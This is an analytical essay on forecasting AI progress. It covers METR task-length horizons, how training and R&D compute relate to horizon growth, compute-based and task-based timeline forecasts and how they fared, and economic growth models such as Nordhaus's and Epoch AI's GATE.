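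The best reply is that hours have a meaning outside the test. Employers pay for them, and labor laws use them, as shash42 (2025) notes in *How to game the METR plot*. At $120 an hour, an employer can hand over jobs worth $960 instead of $480 when agents go from four-hour to eight-hour tasks. No one can put a price on 4 index points without first converting them into something else. Forecasting when agents will be able to finish a 40-hour task also doesn't require a scale whose equal steps are equal gains in capability. The date is the same whether the chart shows hours, their logarithm or index points, as long as the forecaster converts the trend along with the scale.

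Lewis accepts that working time is a reasonable basis for discussing economic value, but doubts that horizons reliably translate into such value. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers went from finding that AI made them about 20% slower to finding, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% faster. The change in developers' working time was much smaller and less certain than the fivefold gain in horizons.

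## How training compute and task length are linked

If growth in compute slows, growth in task length will probably slow too. To estimate by how much, researchers have tried to separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods.

### Task length plotted against compute

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of the same models' training compute. A tenfold increase in compute is associated with about a fivefold increase in task length. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicts task length better than compute does. Among OpenAI's GPT models alone, the fit is much better and task length increases 3.2-fold for the same increase in compute, but this result is based on four models.

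Release date predicts task length well because it reflects everything that improves over time, including training methods, data and compute itself. Alibaba used roughly as much compute for Qwen2 72B as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, yet Qwen2 can do much longer tasks. METR also tests mostly leading models, and one reader of the essay pointed out that compute would probably predict task length much better across models of all sizes. Epoch AI had no compute estimates for several of the best models of the time, including o1 and o3.

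The fivefold figure therefore includes any improvement in methods that accompanied each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line to tasks that would take a person 100 years gives about 10^35 FLOP, or 200 million times Grok 4's training compute. That assumes methods will improve only when compute grows, and by the same amount per tenfold increase as before.

### From R&D compute to time horizons

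Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat compute and methods separately in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They start from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. A developer who finds a way to get the same result with half the compute has doubled A, which is worth as much as doubling C. The time horizon is some function F of effective compute:

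horizon = F(A × C)

Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Then, with continuous growth rates,

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

The next step explains where better methods come from. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker borrow an equation from the economics of research, in which E is the compute spent on experiments:

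growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^φ

More experiments speed up progress, but each gain in A makes the next one harder to find. If E stopped growing, the growth of A would fade toward zero. For A to grow at a constant rate, E^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^φ, and that happens when

growth of A = (λ / φ) × growth of E

If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into one:

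growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ / φ) × growth of R&D compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ / φ at OpenAI. With these values, doubling training compute without changing the methods would lengthen the horizon by 37%. Doubling all R&D compute would eventually lengthen it by about 85%, because the extra experiments would also improve the methods.

Horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the equation implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

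The equation for A has no term for researchers, so having a thousand times as many, human or AI, would not change A. This assumption rules out an acceleration from software alone, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

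Including human researchers in the model changes the result only a little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because companies can't hire very fast, but AI labor could grow much faster.

### What the evidence supports

If ε is constant, plotting log horizon against log training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the slope should be the same across families. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families suit this test because each comes in several sizes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker collected 30 data points, inferring most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own intercept, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

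The lines flatten at the top, which could mean that adding compute will not keep increasing the length of tasks models can complete. One possible reason for the flattening is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. Replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced an equally good model raises the R² to 0.949.

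Some flattening remains, and a curve that allows for it fits slightly better, at 0.972. The compute slowdown implied by OpenAI's budget would delay a one-week horizon by two years if the trend follows the straight line, and by seven years if it follows the curve.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families. It gives evidence only about ε, so it can't show whether experiments lead to better methods.

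*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the papers that introduced them. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used in experiments grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, which is consistent with the idea that progress requires ever larger experiments. But researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could still have developed about half of the innovations. The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute a developer uses to find a method and become confident enough to include it in an expensive training run.

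### The forecast

To estimate dates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumed that the price of computation would keep falling at its 2018–2025 rate. On those assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, the date the simple trend suggests, to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

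The delay is longer at the 80% success rate because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, so it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach the same task length. If each of those takes two years rather than seven months, the delay grows by a little over three years.

For the same reason, the delay shrinks if horizons grow quickly before the slowdown. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours about 14 months later, in the spring of 2027, before a slowdown that starts in 2028 could have any effect.

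### Has the ratio stayed constant?

The theory implies a fixed number of horizon doublings for each doubling of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute doubles every 5.2 months, or 158 days. The ratios in the table are 158 days divided by the horizon doubling times from METR (2026) and from Kinniment and colleagues.

| Horizon trend | Horizon doubling time | Horizon doublings per compute doubling |
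|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 0.8 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1.4 |

The ratio has risen, though sampling error could explain part of the increase, since METR's interval for models since 2023 runs from 1.0 to 1.5. But the trend since 2019 includes the recent fast years, so comparing the two trends understates the difference between the early and late periods.

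If the ratio had stayed at 0.8, compute growth would also have had to speed up, to about 18-fold a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that it has not accelerated.

The theory concerns one company's R&D compute rather than single training runs, so this comparison doesn't quite test it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, with some guesswork about chips and prices. It grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, for a ratio of about 1. In 2025, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose about 80%, enough to buy roughly three times as much compute after accounting for falling prices. If horizons grow tenfold a year, the ratio is about 2, so it has probably risen on this measure too.

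### Why horizons sped up

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to explain the early part of the rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three of the measures, including METR's horizons, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

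Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months, so Epoch AI can't say how much each contributed. The equation also leaves out inference compute. If a model does longer tasks because it uses more inference compute, the horizon grows while R&D compute stays the same, which raises the ratio of horizon to R&D compute.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that the boost from reinforcement learning was temporary and would end once this training took up a large share of compute. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave horizons about ten times longer than otherwise, and growth would then return to the seven-month pace. It predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027, but the November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of it yet.

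By then AI systems were also helping with research at Anthropic, where METR found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. That timing fits the table, where the ratio had already risen among models released before AI could have helped much.

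Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Suppose better methods normally supply half the growth of effective compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If experiments and labor matter equally, tripling the pace through labor alone takes about nine times as much labor.

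Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Kwa (2026) concludes only that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, and others at METR disagree with that analysis.

If AI labor has doubled the pace, the assumption that labor isn't a bottleneck was wrong, at least for Anthropic in 2026. Davidson thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research, but not the possibility that compute will become the limit later.

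I would not put much weight on the exact size of the speedup, though.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Some of the rise in the ratio comes from METR's revision of its task set, which raised the ratio for the period since 2023 from about 1.0 to 1.2 without any change in the AI systems. Errors in the human completion times seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler found that they change the doubling time by at most 10%. If that limit also holds for the November tasks, the latest ratio is between 1.3 and 1.6.

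### If spending stops growing

If spending leveled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve. It would double about every 1.7 years, and at a ratio of 0.8 the horizon would double about every two years. The table shows this case and some milder slowdowns, all assuming that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in spending | Compute doubles every | Horizon doubles every, at a ratio of 0.8 | Horizon doubles every, at a ratio of 1.4 |
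|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 5 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2× | 8 months | 9 to 10 months | 5 months |
| 1.5× | 10 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| None | 21 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Hardware starts to matter as much as budgets when spending growth falls to about 1.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, uncertainty about chip progress would lead directly to uncertainty about task length. At the slower long-run rate that Epoch AI found for graphics chips, a doubling every 2.46 years, the task-length horizon would then take about three years to double at a ratio of 0.8.

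The slowdown wouldn't be immediate, because methods would keep improving for a while. Suppose doubling experimental compute doubles the pace of discovery in the short run (λ = 1), and compute growth suddenly drops from fivefold to 1.49-fold a year. According to the equation for A, the rate of algorithmic progress would still be 50% above its new long-run level two years later.

### How fast methods improve

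The link between training compute and task length depends on how much progress comes from better methods, and estimates of this vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times |
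| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | time horizons | 3.5 times (interval 2 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | capability index, most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | capability index, most efficient models | 9 times (range 3 to 40) |

Most of these estimates are leftovers. Researchers measure total progress, subtract what they think extra compute contributed, and attribute the rest to algorithms. For time horizons, the calculation is

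growth of A = growth of horizon / ε − growth of C

With a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months and training compute that grows fivefold a year, the estimated yearly gain is 30-fold instead of 3.5-fold. The extra gain comes partly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which an estimate based only on pretraining would miss.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed effect of compute, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three generations of Llama models. Based on the Llama 2 models, methods improve about 4-fold a year, while based on the Llama 3.1 models, which gained less from extra compute, methods improve 20-fold to 30-fold. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs and are more suspicious of that estimate.

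There may be no single rate at which AI methods become more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to measure how much each one reduced the compute needed, and most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Even with other innovations from the literature, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

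Much of the missing gain appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolate that it would have needed 77 times as much at the scale of the larger training runs of 2017. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

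Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer but developers had kept buying more compute. Methods would seem to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they wouldn't improve at all when compared with earlier Transformers. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny next to the compute used in later training runs that benefited from it.

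If most efficiency gains work this way, they will slow when compute growth slows, even if researchers keep having good ideas. Horizons would then double every two years if spending levelled off. If methods instead kept improving regardless of compute growth, and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, an ε of 0.454 implies that horizons would double about every 12 months if efficiency tripled each year, and about every four months if it rose 60-fold each year.

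## Dated forecasts made from each measure and how they have fared

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster also has to choose the level the trend must reach. Compute-based forecasters have chosen an amount of effective compute, with chip prices as one of the inputs, while task-based forecasters have chosen a task length. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so scoring so far has mostly covered inputs and intermediate steps.

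### Forecasts from compute

At its simplest, a compute-based forecast is a division:

years to wait = log(compute required / compute now) / log(yearly growth multiple)

Both amounts are effective compute, so the growth multiple combines spending, chip performance per dollar and better methods.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. "Transformative" here means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her main guide was the human brain:

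training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute a model uses per second of thinking, which Cotra put at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs to learn from, and H is the number of seconds it must think per example before it gets useful feedback. (H describes training and is not METR's time horizon.) Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for H and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the compute required for training ranged from about 10^31 FLOP if H is short to 10^38 if it is long. She combined these estimates with others based on evolution, the genome and a human lifetime.

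To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra assumed that chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would each double about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run would rise to around $200 billion before slowing sharply. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the resulting forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

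Cotra's hardware and spending inputs have held up fairly well. She predicted that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much further off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she expected efficiency to improve about 30% a year, and it improved about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Getting from GPT-3 to 10^36 FLOP, for example, takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, which moves the date from about 2043 to 2032.

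Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She then slowed the rate because researchers can't yet tune anything to a transformative task the way they can tune a classifier to a benchmark. Without that adjustment, her rate would have been 1.7-fold a year, still only about half the later estimate on a logarithmic scale.

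Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, used Cotra's distribution of requirements but let AI speed up its own development. Davidson's best guess was that AI trained with 2020 methods could perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. In the model, partial automation raises research output and economic growth, and that growth pays for larger training runs. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's method. According to Davidson, help from AI brought the date forward by about six years and faster growth in spending brought it forward by about two, though other changes partly offset this.

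| FLOP required with 2020 methods | Date by Cotra's method | Date by Davidson's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold difference in the requirement moves Davidson's date by 12 years, or by less than six years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates, and the forecast for full automation moved from 2040 to around 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to correcting the growth rates, but Crox had also cut the requirement for full automation about 5,000-fold, on the assumption that 2024 systems could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Faster growth alone moved the forecast to late 2034, while the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. The larger shift therefore came from a guess about how much work AI could already do, which Crox acknowledged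 was hard to ground in evidence.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, dispenses with brains and starts from a scaling law for language models:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model gets. The other two terms reflect how far the model's text still differs from human text. As they shrink, a judge needs to read more to tell the model's text from a human's. Epoch AI set the threshold at a model whose output an expert would need 2,000 to 222,000 tokens to distinguish from a human expert's. It chose the range with scientific papers in mind, which average about 5,600 tokens, because AI that writes research indistinguishable from human research would probably be transformative.

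People are worse at this than an ideal judge, by a factor of about 53 according to a poll of Epoch AI's staff, which lowers the requirement. Epoch AI also treats the scaling-law figure as an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate research that take less compute than imitating people. It therefore multiplies the requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, on a logarithmic scale, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30.

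The published median was 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and a 9% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100. When Epoch AI revised its inputs in October 2023, it raised the assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, which probably did most to bring the date forward. At the midpoints, this multiplies yearly growth in compute by 1.8, compared with about 1.2 for the change it made to algorithmic progress the same day.

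The new spending range did well, though Epoch AI had three more years of data than Cotra. The range starts from an estimated $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and gives $370 million to $730 million for 2025. Grok 4 cost about $490 million, which is within that range. The median can't be scored before 2029.

### How long a task, and how fast the growth

Forecasters who use training compute have to argue about what a model trained with 10^36 FLOP could do. Forecasters who use task length avoid that problem, but they have to decide which task length matters and whether each doubling will take as long as the last.

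In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) at 50% reliability between late 2028 and early 2031. At the November 2026 rate, agents would reach it more than a year before that range begins.

The forecast date depends on the target task length and the assumed doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February 2025. Reaching a horizon of one working month from there takes 7.4 doublings, and reaching one working year (2,000 hours) takes 11. Forecasters at the time could use a doubling time of about seven months, based on the trend since 2019, or about four months, based on the latest models.

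| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 7 months | June 2029 | July 2031 |

Relative to the forecast in the top left corner, raising the requirement from a month to a year, a factor of 12, delays the date by 14 months. Keeping the requirement at a month but using the slower doubling time delays it by 22 months. The longer requirement adds a fixed 3.6 doublings, whereas an error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so the doubling time matters less as agents approach the requirement. By February 2026, with horizons at about 12 hours, only 3.8 doublings remained to a working month, and raising the requirement to a year would have delayed the date about as much as lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven.

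Growth may also be faster than exponential. One argument for this is that the skills people use on a project of several months are much the same as those they use on a project of several years, so an agent that has them could gain the later doublings cheaply. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 15% less time. The doublings then add up to a finite total:

4 / 0.15 ≈ 27 months

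In a projection starting in February 2025, the horizon would pass a working month in September 2026, a year about three and a half months later, and any length by May 2027. Under this assumption, using a month or a year as the threshold hardly changes the forecast date.

Early results were consistent with both a constant doubling time for task length and a shrinking one. For February 2026, a constant four-month doubling time predicts 8 hours, and the shrinking one predicts 13. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval that easily covers both. For October 2026, the predictions are 32 hours and roughly 370. Reports that the best agents could finish about a week of work fit the constant rate far better, though measurements at that length are still unreliable.

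### Forecasts that ran early and late

The best-known forecast with accelerating growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* projected that if the trend kept speeding up, agents would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. That now looks very unlikely, because going from a work week to even one work year would take a fiftyfold gain in about four months, and the current trend gives a little over twofold. The group presented the scenario as one possibility, and a summary on Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* reports that the group said it was never confident of artificial general intelligence in 2027.

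In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt reviewed a case for very fast progress in 2025 that he had found reasonably compelling. The case was that agents might reach an eight-hour horizon by August because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and training larger models. GPT-5's horizon was nearly two doublings short of that.

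Greenblatt responded by cutting his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years or so, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028 and a month at 80% reliability in about four years. He estimated that AI would need roughly two more years after that to do all research engineering, and then another 3 to 18 months to do the rest of AI research.

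The fast case put the eight-hour mark about six months too late, since Opus 4.6 probably passed it in February 2026. Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days now looks too slow, against about 110 days in METR's November update. A reader asked at the time whether he was reading too much into a single release, which was a fair question in hindsight. Greenblatt himself had noted that the 2025 data fit a one-time bump from o3 just as well as a faster trend.

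Cotra made the opposite mistake five months later, forecasting too low. On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she went higher to allow for the chance that the recent pace was faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, already half her year-end forecast. By March, she had raised her guess for December to over 100 hours.

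Most of that miss came from the doubling time Cotra used. If she had used a doubling time of 3.6 months, she would have forecast about 60 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's task length of 12 hours, the same doubling time gives just under 100 hours, close to her revised guess.

### From task length to the speed of research

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier since *AI 2027*. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. By April 2026, he had moved his median to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He had also cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the task length required, at 80% reliability,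 from three years to one.

With a starting point of two hours, the shorter requirement alone would save about 9 months and the faster doubling about 17. (This uses plain exponential growth, which is simpler than the group's own model.)

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on task length and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about faster-than-exponential growth. They now estimate how long the gain in programmers' speed takes to double, counting 1.5 times the original speed as a gain of 0.5. The required speedup is also uncertain, but speedup is closer to what they want to predict.

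METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. That puts the speed of research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although task length is badly behind it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

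The group now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its different methods gave the following dates for the superhuman researcher.

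| What Lifland and colleagues extended | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Research speedup per point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

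None of the first four forecasts extrapolates the trend in task length. Several use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The full model gives the earliest date because it also counts the further speedup from automation, but requiring it to match a speedup of only 1.2x in May moves that date later.

I would treat the METR figure as the main weakness.

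The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, would make AI's share about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The forecast also projects one company's recent acceleration through a stage that no company has reached.

A much larger panel expects a far longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. This milestone is slightly stricter because a single occupation where AI lags would delay it, but that can hardly explain a gap of two decades. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder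 was already mid-2028.

An earlier forecasting tournament suggests that disagreement over the inputs explains only part of such gaps. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' estimates of compute prices and spending into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 3.75% when asked directly. Superforecasters evidently doubted that the amount of compute the model treats as sufficient would produce transformative AI, or had reasons for caution that the model leaves out.

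But their record on the inputs was poor. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $61 million. This miss is evidence against their judgment of how fast developers would scale up, but weaker evidence about how long AI will take to master every office job. Neither the panel nor the AI Futures Project has a record to check on that question yet.

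## Economic models driven by hardware or compute

To get from a date for capable AI to a growth rate for the economy, economists use a growth model, which calculates each year's output from the labor, machines and other inputs available. They enter a technology trend as the growth rate of one input, and the model weights it by that input's share of income. If computing accounts for 2% of all income and its quantity grows by 50% a year, it adds a little under one percentage point to annual economic growth.

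Over decades, the answer depends much more on what happens to that 2%. When computing gets cheaper, firms use more of it but pay less for each unit, so its share of income can go either way. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how strongly they respond. It is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computing to labor when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. Above 1, the extra quantity outweighs the lower price and computing's share rises. Below 1, its share falls. For a constant σ,

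computing's share / labor's share = constant × (computing / labor)^((σ − 1) / σ)

If computing starts with 10% of income and grows 1,000-fold relative to labor, its share ends at 31% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 1.25, and at 2% when σ is 0.8. The hardware trend is the same in both cases, but by the end of the second it has little effect on the economy.

### Computing as capital that gets cheaper

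*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses this reasoning to examine the claim that progress in computing will soon make economic growth accelerate without limit. The details below come from a revised version (Nordhaus, 2017), whose data run to 2014 or 2015. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

The model has two inputs, labor L and information capital K:

output = F(A × K, L)

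The variable A is the quality of each unit of capital, and its growth represents the falling price of computing. A fixed share of output goes into buying more capital. The long-run result depends on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share of income | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | falls toward zero | slows to the growth rate of labor |
| Exactly 1 | constant | constant |
| Above 1 | rises toward 100% | keeps accelerating |

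In the middle case, output growth equals labor growth plus α / (1 − α) times the growth of A, where α is capital's share of income. If that share is a third, capital improves by 10% a year and the labor force is constant, output grows 5% a year forever.

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is above 1, labor gradually stops limiting production, and output becomes proportional to the capital stock multiplied by its productivity (A × K). More output then buys more capital, and each new unit is more productive than the last. Nordhaus simulated this with σ at 1.25, a constant labor force and capital improving by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. Wages also rose steeply, although workers' share of income fell toward zero. Faster hardware progress would bring the acceleration forward, but no rate of progress would cause one if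 σ stayed below 1.

Consumers can also shift their spending toward goods that get cheaper. Nordhaus found that this could raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so it couldn't cause unlimited acceleration. In US data since 1929, the categories with the fastest-falling prices lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

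Nordhaus then proposed six tests of whether the acceleration was approaching, and defined its arrival as growth above 20% a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of them with current US data and drops the others. The table gives its readings for July 1, 2026.

| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
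| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | ambiguous | dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
| Faster productivity growth | no | neutral |
| Rising share of income for capital | yes | strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | no | dropped, could go either way |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | yes | mild to strong evidence, on three series |
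| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | no | dropped, no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the growth acceleration was not near, and even the two tests that came out positive put it far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share was about 40% in the United States and had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2100. By a similar extrapolation, information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock.

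The test of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, matters most in theory but was the least informative. Published estimates ran from about 0.7 to 1.25, and Nordhaus's own estimates ranged from 0.5 to 1.3, depending on the period and on whether the calculation allowed for a trend in technology. Past values may also be a poor guide, because nearly all the data come from machines that still needed an operator. Nordhaus points out that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, whereas cutting it from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot.

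The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added other series, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. Six are neutral, four give mild evidence of transformation and two give strong evidence, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". "Strong" means that a series is higher than in 95% of simulations in which its trend went flat after 2010, so a share that has been rising for decades can qualify just by continuing to rise. This applies to both strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Output and productivity growth, which would show an acceleration most directly, are still near their usual levels.

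The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output on the grounds that machines able to run production by themselves would produce ever more per unit of capital, so the ratio would eventually fall. Nordhaus's own equation for the accelerating case implies the same, at least for capital not adjusted for quality. If output is proportional to A × K, output per unit of K rises with A.

### From investment to automated tasks

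Nordhaus's model treats better computers as more capital and doesn't specify which jobs they can do. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, adds a step that determines this.

It starts with investment, which buys compute:

yearly change in compute stock = investment × H − 0.3 × compute stock

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and it starts at about 10^18. About 30% of the stock wears out or fails each year, and expanding it quickly costs extra. Multiplying the stock by algorithmic efficiency, S, gives effective compute. Better algorithms make every installed chip more useful, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. H initially grows 27.5% a year and S 70%, both slower than most later estimates. After that, their growth depends on research spending.

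Part of the effective compute goes into training, which determines the share of the world's work tasks that AI is able to do:

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C / C₀) / log(T / C₀)

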